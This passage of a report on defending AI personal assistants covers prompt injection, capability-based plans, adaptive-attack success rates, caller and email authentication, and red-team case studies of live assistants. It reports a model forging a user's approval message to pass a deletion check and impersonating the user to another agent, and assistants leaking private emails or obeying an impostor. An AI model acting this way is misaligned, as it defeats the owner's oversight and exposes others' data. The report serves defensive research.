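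This protects the owner only if the software handles the stranger's email in a separate run that holds only the token. If the model has the right to send files while it reads the email, the stranger can try to make it send them. OpenClaw recommends separate installations for people who don't trust each other. A capability system could provide the same kind of separation for every message, since each run can have its own rights.

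The roofer could get a longer-lasting token for arranging the roof work. This could be a macaroon, a kind of token that *CAPMAS* (2026) uses, which would let him add restrictions without contacting the owner but never remove any. He could give his scaffolder a version that works only for Tuesday. Miller and colleagues describe how the owner could later cut them both off, by giving the roofer access to a small go-between program instead of the calendar and switching the program off when the job is done.

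Identity matters again if the owner wants to control who uses the tokens. *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties each capability to a holder and a purpose, which should make a stolen copy less useful, but the software then has to recognise the holder. One person could also ask for a thousand tokens under different names and fill the owner's week with proposals. The software could limit how many tokens it issues or charge a small price, which is all such a low-value permission needs.

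### Where this view parts from permission intersection

Permission intersection, the rule in Conflux, blocks an action if anyone who influenced it lacks permission to take it. Under the capability view, the owner's request can authorise the action, and other people's text can fill in details the plan leaves open to them. Ava's assistant could then update a customer's record from Ben's report even if Ben had no right to edit records, as long as Ava had that right and had asked for the status in his report to go into a specific field of the record.

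Neither rule is stricter in every case:

| Case | Permission intersection | Permission attached to the request |
|---|---|---|
| The owner orders the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice | Blocked, because the supplier may not make payments | Allowed, if the policy accepts the account number |
| A newsletter asks for the owner's bank statement | Blocked, because a stranger may not send files | Blocked, because the owner didn't ask to send one |
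| Somebody changes the account number on the invoice | Blocked along with the genuine invoice | Allowed, if the policy takes account numbers from invoices |
| A colleague who may make payments hides an order to pay a friend | Allowed | Blocked, because the owner didn't ask for it |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also takes an intersection of permissions, but only across the people and programs that delegated the task. If the owner's assistant passes a job to a travel company's program, that program can do only what everyone in the chain may do. The tile supplier delegated nothing to the assistant, so the supplier's lack of permission to make payments doesn't limit the assistant.

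Li and colleagues tested PACE's two checks separately on a set of AgentDojo tasks. Either check alone stopped every attack, but the assistant completed about 14% of the tasks with only the path check and 65% with only the check on authority. The path check is cruder than permission intersection, since it doesn't account for which writers may do what. Still, the comparison suggests that blocking actions because of what influenced them can stop a lot of work that the owner's request would have authorised.

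### False details in an approved slot

Permission intersection stops the altered invoice only by stopping the genuine one too. CaMeL can let both through. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* gives a similar example of a program that reads the owner's calendar and emails a summary to John. Someone who plants text in the calendar can change what the summary says but not who receives it.

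Tags help prevent leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an assistant whose second model reads an email together with the owner's private notes. The email causes that model to quote the notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. If the interpreter tags the notes as private and gives the same tag to any answer based on them, it can block the reply.

No tag can show that an account number is false. The genuine invoice and the altered one both arrive as an attachment from the roofer's account, so they get the same tags. Fan and colleagues say that PACT doesn't address harmful content in a slot that is allowed to hold outside content. As with Fides and Conflux, the owner can accept only known account numbers, but then new suppliers need the owner's attention.

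The plan does limit the damage. Someone who changes the account number on the invoice can redirect this payment but can't add a second one or send a file. If the amount also comes from the invoice, the thief can raise it, so the owner's order or a standing policy needs to set a maximum. An owner who expects to pay a known roofer about $800 for tiles might accept the risk of a redirected payment, but a company that pays hundreds of suppliers probably shouldn't.

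Capabilities don't help much with the search for the best-reviewed plumber either. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks in which a seller tricks an assistant into preferring the seller's product, because the task already requires enough authority to buy it.

### Tasks whose next step depends on what the assistant reads

A plan can allow for some things that aren't known when it is written. For the second half of the owner's order, it could apply Fides's yes-or-no question about meeting requests to each of the week's emails, and offer times if the answer is yes. A malicious email can cause a false "yes", so that its sender is offered some of the owner's free times, but it can't add a step to the plan.

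This doesn't work when the email itself contains the task. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an assistant to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy lets the assistant search only for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack, so the assistant needs three more tools and the user has to approve an expansion of the policy. Once the assistant learns the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails then tells the assistant to forward the inbox to an outside address. Forwarding it would need another expansion, which the user can refuse.

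The method works here because somebody can tell the two expansions apart. Both come from text the assistant has read, but the user knows that Alice's list is supposed to contain instructions and that the other email isn't, so who wrote the text matters again. Under PACE's rule, Alice's list could never add to the assistant's authority. The owner would have to say in advance what the list may ask for, or give a second order after seeing it.

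*ARGUS* (2026) also finds that constraints drawn from the owner's request aren't enough for tasks that depend on what the assistant reads. It traces each argument to the passages that support it and labels those passages benign or anomalous. An argument with no traceable support counts as anomalous. This gives the assistant more freedom than a fixed plan does, but it requires the software to judge which passages to trust, a judgement the capability view was supposed to make less important.

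### Who writes the policies

An owner who says "pay the roofer's invoice" hasn't specified a maximum amount, an acceptable source for the account number, or whether the assistant may pay in instalments, so somebody has to turn the request into rules. *CAPMAS* points out that although nobody can widen the rights a macaroon grants, the token doesn't determine which rights a request in ordinary language calls for.

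Progent uses a model to write the first policy from only the owner's request and the list of tools, so an email can't have influenced it. The model can still misunderstand the request. Hand-written rules avoid that risk, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* calls writing them error-prone. PACE compiles its capabilities with fixed code, but in the experiments this code relied on policies and tool descriptions that Li and colleagues had prepared for each benchmark. A private owner would need someone to do the same work for their email, bank and calendar.

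Fan and colleagues' automatic system assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments across 20 real tools, and correctly identified the source of a value 77.4% of the time. Some arguments are ambiguous even to a careful reader, since a field called "query" might hold harmless search words in one tool and a database command in another. PACT treats unclear fields cautiously, so some of its mistakes block legitimate work instead of letting an attack through.

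Permanent rules can make up for some mistakes in the rules for a single task. Progent lets an owner, a developer or a company set policies that the model can't override, such as a ban on emailing bank statements to new addresses. A private owner could probably manage five such rules, which is much less work than grading every contact.

The view also works better for narrow requests such as "pay the roofer's invoice", which calls for one payment, than for broad ones such as "deal with my inbox", which could justify almost anything the assistant can do. A proactive assistant may have no recent request, only a standing instruction from months ago. If the owner pastes a stranger's email into the request and writes "sort this out", the planning model reads the stranger's words before it writes the plan.

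## The case for leaving the judgement to the model or the user

If an owner pastes in a stranger's email and writes "sort this out", somebody has to work out what the stranger wants and whether the owner would want it too. Rules about who can write into the context can't settle either question. The fifth view is that the model should make these judgements, except when a mistake would be serious, in which case the owner should decide.

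Employers already treat human secretaries this way. They let a secretary keep the key to the filing cabinet while reading strangers' letters, because they trust the secretary to tell a genuine request from a trick.

Suppose an unfamiliar courier emails the owner to say that nobody was home and asks to come back on Thursday. Under the permission table for the four messages, a stranger's words can't lead to a booked appointment, so the software blocks a booking that both of them want. Much of the work people would like to hand over also starts with a message from a stranger, such as a customer's first enquiry or a note from a child's new teacher.

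Rules based on who the writer is can also give people too much access. A contact may be a colleague with a grudge or a thief using a colleague's account, and either one gets a contact's permissions. A model that reads the message can detect an unusual request, such as a roofer's first request for a copy of the owner's passport.

The same action for the same kind of sender can also be right in one case and wrong in another. If a stranger asks for "the brochure you promised", the assistant can search the owner's sent mail for the promise. A table that only sets whether strangers may cause the assistant to send a file gives the same result whether or not the owner made the promise.

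But the comparison with a secretary is imperfect, because copies of a model share their weaknesses, while a trick that fools one secretary may not fool the next. Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it. The case for relying on the model therefore depends heavily on how rarely attackers can fool it.

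### How developers train a model to rank sources

The usual method goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024. They ranked the texts a model reads, with the developer's system message first, then the user's message, then the model's own earlier output, and finally tool results such as web pages. They then trained a model on two kinds of example.

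In one kind of training example, the instructions at different levels fit together. The system message might ask for a poem and the user might ask for it in Spanish, and the training rewarded the model for writing a Spanish poem. In the other kind, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and the training rewarded the model for answering as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For simplicity, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction on a web page or in a tool's result as conflicting.

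They applied this to GPT-3.5, which became much better at resisting attacks, including types missing from its training, but also began to refuse some harmless requests. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt mention several related methods from other researchers. StruQ gives the model instructions and data in separate parts of a structured query, and SecAlign trains the model to prefer safe responses.

OpenAI turned the ranking into a public rulebook, the Model Spec. In its 2025 versions, quoted text, attachments and tool results have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user can give those instructions authority by asking the model to follow them. In 2026 OpenAI also released IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks in which a short program can check whether the model obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. The tasks are built so that a model can't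 do well by refusing everything.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when it decides what to do for the user.

Under both documents, neither the hidden paragraph in the newsletter nor the stranger's request for a meeting has any authority. The assistant should still act on the stranger's request, because the owner has asked it to find a time for anyone who wants to meet. This is close to the capability view, in which authority comes from the owner's request. But CaMeL's interpreter enforces that rule in ordinary code, while a trained model has only learned to follow it.

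The model also needs some indication of which text came from outside. OpenClaw puts boundary markers around the text of attached files and labels the source as external.

### What adaptive attackers did to earlier defences

Researchers used to test a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading this could be. It tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates, using attacks designed for each one. Some attacks came from automated search, which tried a message and used the system's response to improve the message. Others came from people competing for prizes. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

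Developers have since changed how they test. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason not to rely on fixed lists of attacks, and uses Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that trains an automated attacker against the test scenarios. Models have also improved. In late 2025, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Attacks on some rival models succeeded up to 92% of the time.

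VentureBeat reported a similar rise in attack success over repeated attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

### How often attacks succeed now

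The figures for Fable 5.1 date from September 2026, before Anthropic released the newest version, Fable 5.2, in November. They come from several tests that give the attacker very different advantages.

In the broadest one, Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios that involved coding, using tools or operating a computer. People had written the attacks for public contests, and Gray Swan selected ones that worked on many models. A success meant that the model took a harmful action, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Anthropic reports these chances that an attacker succeeds at least once:

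| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Repeated attempts help slightly less than independent ones would. A 0.4% chance per attempt would grow to 5.8% after 15 independent attempts, but the figure for Opus 5 is 4.8%.

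These rates also depend on how recent the attacks are. When Opus 5 came out, its rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% and Fable 5's was 2.8%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's later report included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and both rates more than doubled. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, but the newer attacks are probably the main reason for the increase.

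The other tests used attackers that had practised on the scenarios or on an earlier Claude model. "Extra safeguards" means probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, the term also covers a classifier that checks the model's proposed actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with extra safeguards |
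|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Using a browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios, but Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The difference is even larger for Opus 5, whose rate without extra safeguards rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Nasr and colleagues also found that a good result against one attacker is weak evidence of the result against the next.

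Anthropic calls these coding tests highly permissive because a real attacker usually can't practise on the owner's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. That reasoning is fair for an attack on one private company, but less reassuring for an assistant that millions of people use, because an attacker can open an account and practise on the same product.

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which the system uses when a filter detects content related to hacking. In the stronger coding test, all the successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may therefore be much harder to fool than the table suggests, but an owner is exposed to whichever model answers. An attacker might add technical-looking text on purpose to set off the filter.

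Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes prompt injection as "approaching solved" and thinks it is safe in practice to assume an agent won't fall for one. He also notes that a 0.1% failure rate will produce failures if somebody tries a thousand times. He wants users to be able to stop the system from switching to the weaker model.

The browser result is the most relevant to assistants like Muse and Dots, which browse and buy things. With all the safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted all 1,100 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.27%. The uncertainty is larger because the attempts were repeats in only 110 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable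 in other settings.

Companies are hard to compare because they publish different results on prompt injection. A VentureBeat comparison of models from the first half of 2026 found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of environment and for repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connected apps, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5.6, attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct messages. An assistant that reads email mostly faces attacks through outside content.

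An owner also can't assume that the most powerful model resists injection best. In the contest that OpenClaw cites, attack success rates fell from 1.3% against the smallest Claude model to 1.0% against the middle one and 0.5% against the largest. But in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 failed 0.28% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 5.

### Two identical messages from different people

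Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give a short proof that a defence based only on the model's input can't guarantee security, however good models become.

Suppose the assistant receives this text: "We have to move Thursday's roof work to Monday. Please rebook." In one case, the roofer wrote it, and the owner allows the roofer's messages to lead to a booking. In the other, a neighbour who wants a quiet Thursday wrote the same words, and the owner gives the neighbour no such permission. Everything else in the context, including the owner's request, is the same in both cases.

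Let *h* stand for everything the model sees, and let D(*h*) be the defence's decision to allow or refuse the booking. Since *h* is the same in both cases, D(*h*) must be the same too:

- If the defence allows the booking, it allows the neighbour to do something the owner hasn't permitted.
- If it refuses, it stops the roofer from doing something the owner has permitted.

The result covers any defence that works from the text or the model's internal state, including probes and special training, because such a defence needs to know who wrote the message and *h* doesn't contain that information.

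The published proof covers defences that always make the same decision in the same situation, but making the decision partly random doesn't help. If the defence allows the booking with probability *q*, it wrongly allows the neighbour's booking with probability *q* and wrongly refuses the roofer's with probability 1 − *q*. The two probabilities add up to 1, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount.

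A defender of the model might answer that real messages come with a sender's address. If the software prints a verified phone number above each message, the two contexts are no longer identical and the model can tell the roofer from the neighbour. That works, but the protection comes from the software's record of the sender. The model still has to take the number into account, and in the worst case, which the proof assumes, it doesn't.

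The proof also defines security so that an action is wrong if anyone who influenced it lacked permission for it. Someone who cares only whether an action helps the owner could reject that definition. If the neighbour happened to be right that the roofer was coming on Monday, the forbidden booking would do no harm. But the assistant would have got it right by luck, since it could not tell the true message from the false one.

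### When a low failure rate is good enough

The proof rules out a guarantee, but people rely on many things that have none. An owner may reasonably accept a few failures if each one is cheap. Let *m* be the share of strangers' messages that are attacks, *p* the chance that an attack succeeds and *L* the owner's loss when one does:

expected loss per message = m × p × L

The table uses a success rate of 1% and invented losses:

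| What a successful attack does | Loss | Expected loss if 1% of messages are attacks | Expected loss if half are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books a false appointment | $20 | 0.2 cents | 10 cents |
| Redirects an $800 payment | $800 | 8 cents | $4 |
| Leaks files that allow identity theft | $20,000 | $2 | $100 |

Suppose not having to handle a stranger's message is worth 50 cents to the owner. Letting the model book appointments is then worthwhile even if half the messages are attacks. Letting it make payments is worthwhile only with the losses in the first column. The second column is more realistic if those attacks are profitable, because attackers will send more messages. The file permission is not worthwhile in either column.

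Being able to undo an action reduces *L*. The owner can delete a false appointment or throw away a bad draft if they notice it in time, but they can't undo the disclosure of a bank statement once someone has read it. The courier's request to come back on Thursday is therefore a good candidate for the model's judgement, and the newsletter's request for a bank statement isn't.

Advocates of fixed rules also need the model's judgement to choose among several permitted actions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that permissions and a record of who wrote into the context aren't enough to make that choice. They imagine two tasks with the same people, the same permissions and the same two allowed actions, where one action completes the first task and the other completes the second. A rule that sees only the people and their permissions can't choose correctly in both tasks, because it doesn't know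 what the owner is trying to do.

In the running example, both the owner's and the stranger's words may lead to an email with free times. The permission table doesn't show whether to offer the stranger Tuesday morning, which the owner likes to keep for writing, or Wednesday afternoon. It also doesn't show whether the message is a serious request or a sales pitch the owner would rather ignore, so an assistant could obey every rule and still fill the owner's week with unwanted sales meetings.

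Buckley and Schroeder de Witt conclude that a system needs both rules that determine which actions are allowed and a model that selects among them. This counts against the strongest version of the fifth view, that good judgement makes the rules unnecessary. But it also means owners need a model with good judgement even if the rules work perfectly.

### Asking the owner to confirm

The other version of this view leaves the decision to the owner. The assistant prepares an action, and the software shows it to the owner and waits for approval. Meta's Rule of Two falls back on this for the riskiest tasks.

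The best argument for confirmation is that the owner often knows things that aren't in the context, such as whether the roofer has finished the job and whether $800 sounds right for the tiles. If something looks odd, the owner can phone the roofer and may learn that an account number is false, which a label or a permission table can't show.

Confirmation also lets the assistant do things that a fixed rule would forbid. The owner can approve a first payment to a new supplier without allowing payments to every supplier. If the stranger who asked for half an hour turns out to be an old school friend, the owner can approve a whole afternoon.

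Leaving the judgement to the owner works best when an attack leads to an action that looks out of place. If the newsletter's hidden paragraph fools the model, the owner sees a request to email a bank statement to an unknown address, and will probably refuse. The altered invoice is harder to catch because the owner expected to pay for tiles, the amount is right, and only the account number is wrong. Few people know their tile supplier's account number, so the owner has to notice that nothing confirms it.

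For the owner to judge an action well, the approval screen has to show the right details. "Pay the roofer's invoice?" is nearly useless. A better screen would show the amount and the account number, and say that the number came from an email attachment and that the owner has never paid this account. Ordinary code should take these details from the action the software is about to carry out. If the model writes the description, a message that has fooled the model may also shape what the owner reads.

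The software also has to record the approval itself. Anthropic describes a case from its internal use of Fable 5.1 in which a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. The model passed the check by quoting a message the user had never written, which began "Bypass limit for deletes please". In another case, a second agent refused to post a code review because "a peer's message isn't consent." Fable 5.1 then started a new agent and wrote to it while posing as the user, but a safeguard blocked that command. Anthropic found such behaviour in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and no outside attacker was involved. Because the model can fake a typed approval, the software should accept approvals only through a channel the model can't write to, such as a button on the owner's phone.

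This is a lot to expect of the owner, who has to be available when the question arrives, read it, know which detail could be wrong and sometimes check it with someone else. When Anthropic launched Cowork, its assistant for office work, in January 2026, Willison said it was unfair to tell people who aren't programmers to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. An owner can judge whether they want to pay a roofer, but they can't be expected to judge whether a command or a web address is dangerous.

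Frequent questions also use up the time the assistant was supposed to save, and people who see too many may approve them without reading. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, treats unnecessary requests for approval as a problem to correct. Software can answer the routine questions instead. The default mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, now uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous actions. This spares the user many interruptions, but some questions still need the user's answer, such as whether the roofer finished the job.

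An owner could require confirmation only for the few actions that are expensive and hard to undo. In the running example, the assistant would offer the stranger some free times without asking, and would ask the owner only about the payment. The owner would have a reason to read that question carefully, and could phone the roofer before approving the payment.

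## Can an assistant know who is contacting it?

All five views need the software to recognise somebody. An allowlist or a permission table works only if the software can match a message to the right name, and a price for strangers works only if a stranger can't pass as a contact. Even the capability view, which depends least on who wrote an email, needs the software to tell whether an order came from the owner.

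Phone companies have worked on this problem for years, and there are now good measurements of how well their solution works.

### Why callers could forge their numbers

The caller's side supplies the number that the recipient of a phone call sees, and networks traditionally passed it on without checking it. Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig (2014), in *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements*, explain that internet telephony then gave attackers inexpensive new tools for impersonating numbers. Networks couldn't forbid callers to show a different number, because some have good reasons to. For example, a business may want its main number to appear when an employee calls from another line.

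*Secure Telephone Identity Threat Model*, from the internet standards body IETF, says the starkest attacks are on automated systems that use the calling number as a security check. An assistant that obeyed anyone who called from its owner's number would be such a system.

### How a phone company signs a call

The American answer is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards that phone companies use to sign calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates US phone networks and requires most companies to use it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, describes how it works:

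1. The caller's phone company chooses a grade, A, B or C, for how well it knows the caller and the caller's right to the number. This grade is called an attestation.
2. The company puts the number, the grade and its own name into a small block of data and signs it with a secret key.
3. The signed block travels with the call.
4. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with a matching public key. It can then use the grade to help decide whether to block or label the call.

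| Attestation | Does the company know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No, or not well enough | No |

An honest caller can get an A, a B or a C. If the roofer calls from his mobile phone, his carrier can sign the call with an A because it knows who he is and gave him the number. If he calls through an internet service that shows his mobile number, that service may know who he is but not whether the number is his, so the call would normally get a B. A call that enters the country through an international gateway gets a C.

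The signature identifies the company that signed the call, but *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) points out that the information about the caller rests entirely on that company's word. According to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that oversees the system, more than 1,900 companies take part, and the smallest pay $450 a year. A recipient who trusts every A trusts all of these companies to check their customers properly.

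### What the data show about signed robocalls

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) uses data from hundreds of phone companies that buy its software:

| Attestation | Share of calls received | Robocalls among these calls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A call with a C is almost five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A, so the grade is informative. But many more calls get an A. Out of 10,000 calls, the table implies about 54 robocalls with an A, 22 with a B and 62 with a C. An assistant that accepted every call with an A would let in about 39% of these signed robocalls, though very few of the calls it accepted would be robocalls.

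Some phone companies sign far more robocalls than others. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A-level attestation to 71% of the calls they signed in August. Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024) compared several independent sources of data, including phone lines set up to attract unwanted calls, in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*. They report on their project's website, RobocallScience, that robocallers have adapted to STIR/SHAKEN and still scam people.

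The FCC also quotes evidence from companies and trade groups. The American Bankers Association and others analysed 12,900 calls that illegally showed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. A phone company that gives a B does not vouch for the number, so some of these grades may have been correct. The call-analysis company TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, which should never get an A, and found that certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of theirs and smaller carriers to 57%. Some of the companies behind such figures sell services for identifying callers, which gives them a reason to stress the system's failures, but the FCC also accepts that improper grades are a problem.

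Many calls are unsigned. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, and *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains that a call loses its signature when it crosses an older link. According to TNS, 85% of calls between the largest US carriers were signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of calls between smaller carriers were. TransNexus found that 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026, the highest share it has recorded. At that rate, an assistant that rejected unsigned calls would turn away nearly half of all calls.

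Companies that sign badly have rarely lost the right to sign. In 2025 the system's administrator revoked the credentials of 99 companies for unpaid fees and another 99 for failing to supply revenue data, though some later got them back. The FCC says the governance authority has never permanently revoked credentials on its own initiative for any other reason. In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring better evidence before a company gives an A.

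Signatures are more useful for finding out who let a call onto the network, because they identify the company. *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (Telecompaper, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC cut off eight companies that had ignored requests to trace illegal calls. Less than a week later, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) gives Chinese espionage as a second reason for that vote. These actions may discourage careless companies, but they come after the calls have arrived.

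Even if every phone company graded its calls correctly, a scammer could get a number in his own name and receive an A. The FCC acknowledged in October 2025 that authentication often doesn't identify the caller. When the caller is a stranger, a verified number shows only that he probably has a right to use it. Verification is much more useful when the number matches one the owner already knows, because an impostor would then need an A for that particular number.

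STIR/SHAKEN also covers only calls, and many owners will text their assistants. US mobile carriers must block texts that claim to come from certain numbers, such as unused ones and those whose holders have asked for blocking, according to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025). That wouldn't normally block spoofed texts from the roofer's number, because he uses it to send texts.

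### The same checks for email

Email has three related checks, which verify the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign:

- **SPF** lets a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** lets a domain sign each message, so the recipient's server can detect later changes to the signed parts.
- **DMARC** tests whether the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner ask recipients to reject messages that fail.

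An email provider that signs a message is like a phone company that signs a call. The signature confirms the domain, and the recipient relies on the provider to make sure that only the right customer can use each address. The stranger who wants a half-hour meeting can pass all three checks with a free account, and a thief can pass them by registering a domain one letter different from the roofer's. As with phone numbers, the checks are most useful when the software compares the exact address with one the owner has already approved.

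### How changeable names got past OpenClaw's allowlists

Chat apps have an advantage over the phone network because one company runs the whole service and gives each account a permanent ID, but the assistant's software still has to use that ID. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) examined OpenClaw's security advisories (published reports of flaws) in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*. Of the 190 advisories in their February snapshot, 35 concerned messaging channels. In 13 of those, a sender could get past the allowlist because the software treated a changeable name as proof of identity. By mid-April, the total had grown to 470 advisories, 119 of them about messaging channels.

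Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat app, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change at any time. OpenClaw compared both with the allowlist and accepted a match on either. If an owner had approved the ID "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and pass the check.

The Telegram flaw described earlier was similar, because OpenClaw accepted usernames that contacts could give up and other people could claim. OpenClaw's developers had written an automated test to confirm that approved usernames worked in groups, and since the fix the same test has checked that they don't work.

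For both fixes, the developers only had to delete the code that allowed a second way to gain access, because the apps already supplied a permanent ID and OpenClaw already checked it. For Telegram, they also added a tool that looks up each listed username and replaces it with the account's permanent number, since contacts listed by username would otherwise have lost access. If somebody else had already claimed a username, the tool would presumably record that person's number, so owners should check the result.

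Suwansathit and colleagues blame the 13 flaws on the design more than on any one programmer. Each channel had its own code for recognising senders, and different developers made the same mistake separately. The researchers think a single shared function would have prevented all 13.

In ten of the other channel advisories, OpenClaw didn't properly check that a message came from the chat app's servers. A permanent ID doesn't help in these cases, because an attacker who can forge the whole message can fill in any ID.

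### Two weeks of live assistants

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a message gets through and the model has to work out who sent it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used and attacked live assistants built on OpenClaw. Of the six that appear in the study, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on the model Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

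Each assistant had its own virtual machine, and the assistants used email and Discord, a group chat app. They could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and rewrite their own instructions. These permissions are far broader than most owners should grant.

Doug and Mira carried out most of the file operations that a non-owner requested, including ones with no clear purpose. Another researcher, who was also not the owner, told Ash that he was short of time and asked for a list of all emails since the previous day. Ash gave him 124 records with senders' addresses and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent him the text of nine unrelated emails.

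The AI assistant Jarvis refused when a researcher who didn't own the mailbox asked directly for a Social Security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis disclosed it, including the number, bank account and medical details. Jarvis based its decisions on what the text contained, but the researcher had no right to see anything in the mailbox.

An AI assistant called Ash had an owner called Chris. A researcher whom Ash had already refused changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that his permanent user ID hadn't changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash no longer had the earlier conversation in its context and accepted him as the owner. He got Ash to delete the files that held its memory and instructions, change its name and give him administrative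 access.

After the two weeks, one of the researchers used the same trick to have Ash email a made-up accusation against a fictional person to its whole mailing list.

Discord supplied the same user ID in both channels, so the information needed to catch the impostor was available. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the assistant's instructions. It would be safer for ordinary code to compare the IDs before the model sees the message, as OpenClaw's pairing policy does for private messages.

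A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher controlled the document on GitHub. He later added "holidays" with special rules. Under the rules for one holiday, Ash was supposed to get other assistants to shut down, so it sent Flux a manipulative email. He also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when he asked it to enforce the list. Ash shared the link with another assistant without being asked. The researcher never had to pose as the owner, because Ash had accepted the document once and didn't check who changed it afterwards.

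**Attempts that failed.** Shapira and colleagues also describe attacks that the assistants resisted:

- One assistant refused to spread a fake system announcement with instructions hidden in an encoded string. It also refused instructions in an image, false configuration commands and more than a dozen variations on fake administrator tags.
- An assistant refused to forge the sender of an email, even when a researcher called it a harmless technical challenge.
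- Jarvis, which had already disclosed private emails, refused to alter a bank account number in the stored messages.
- After a researcher made the same file request to Doug and Mira, Doug warned Mira that it looked like social engineering, and Mira decided to stop complying.

Several researchers had also failed to impersonate the owner before one of them tried a new channel.

These case studies don't show how often such attacks succeed, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. The models and OpenClaw have also changed since February 2026. The broad permissions explain why the impostor could do so much damage, but not why Ash took him for Chris. An assistant with access only to a calendar could make the same mistake, with much smaller consequences.

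### The right account in the wrong hands

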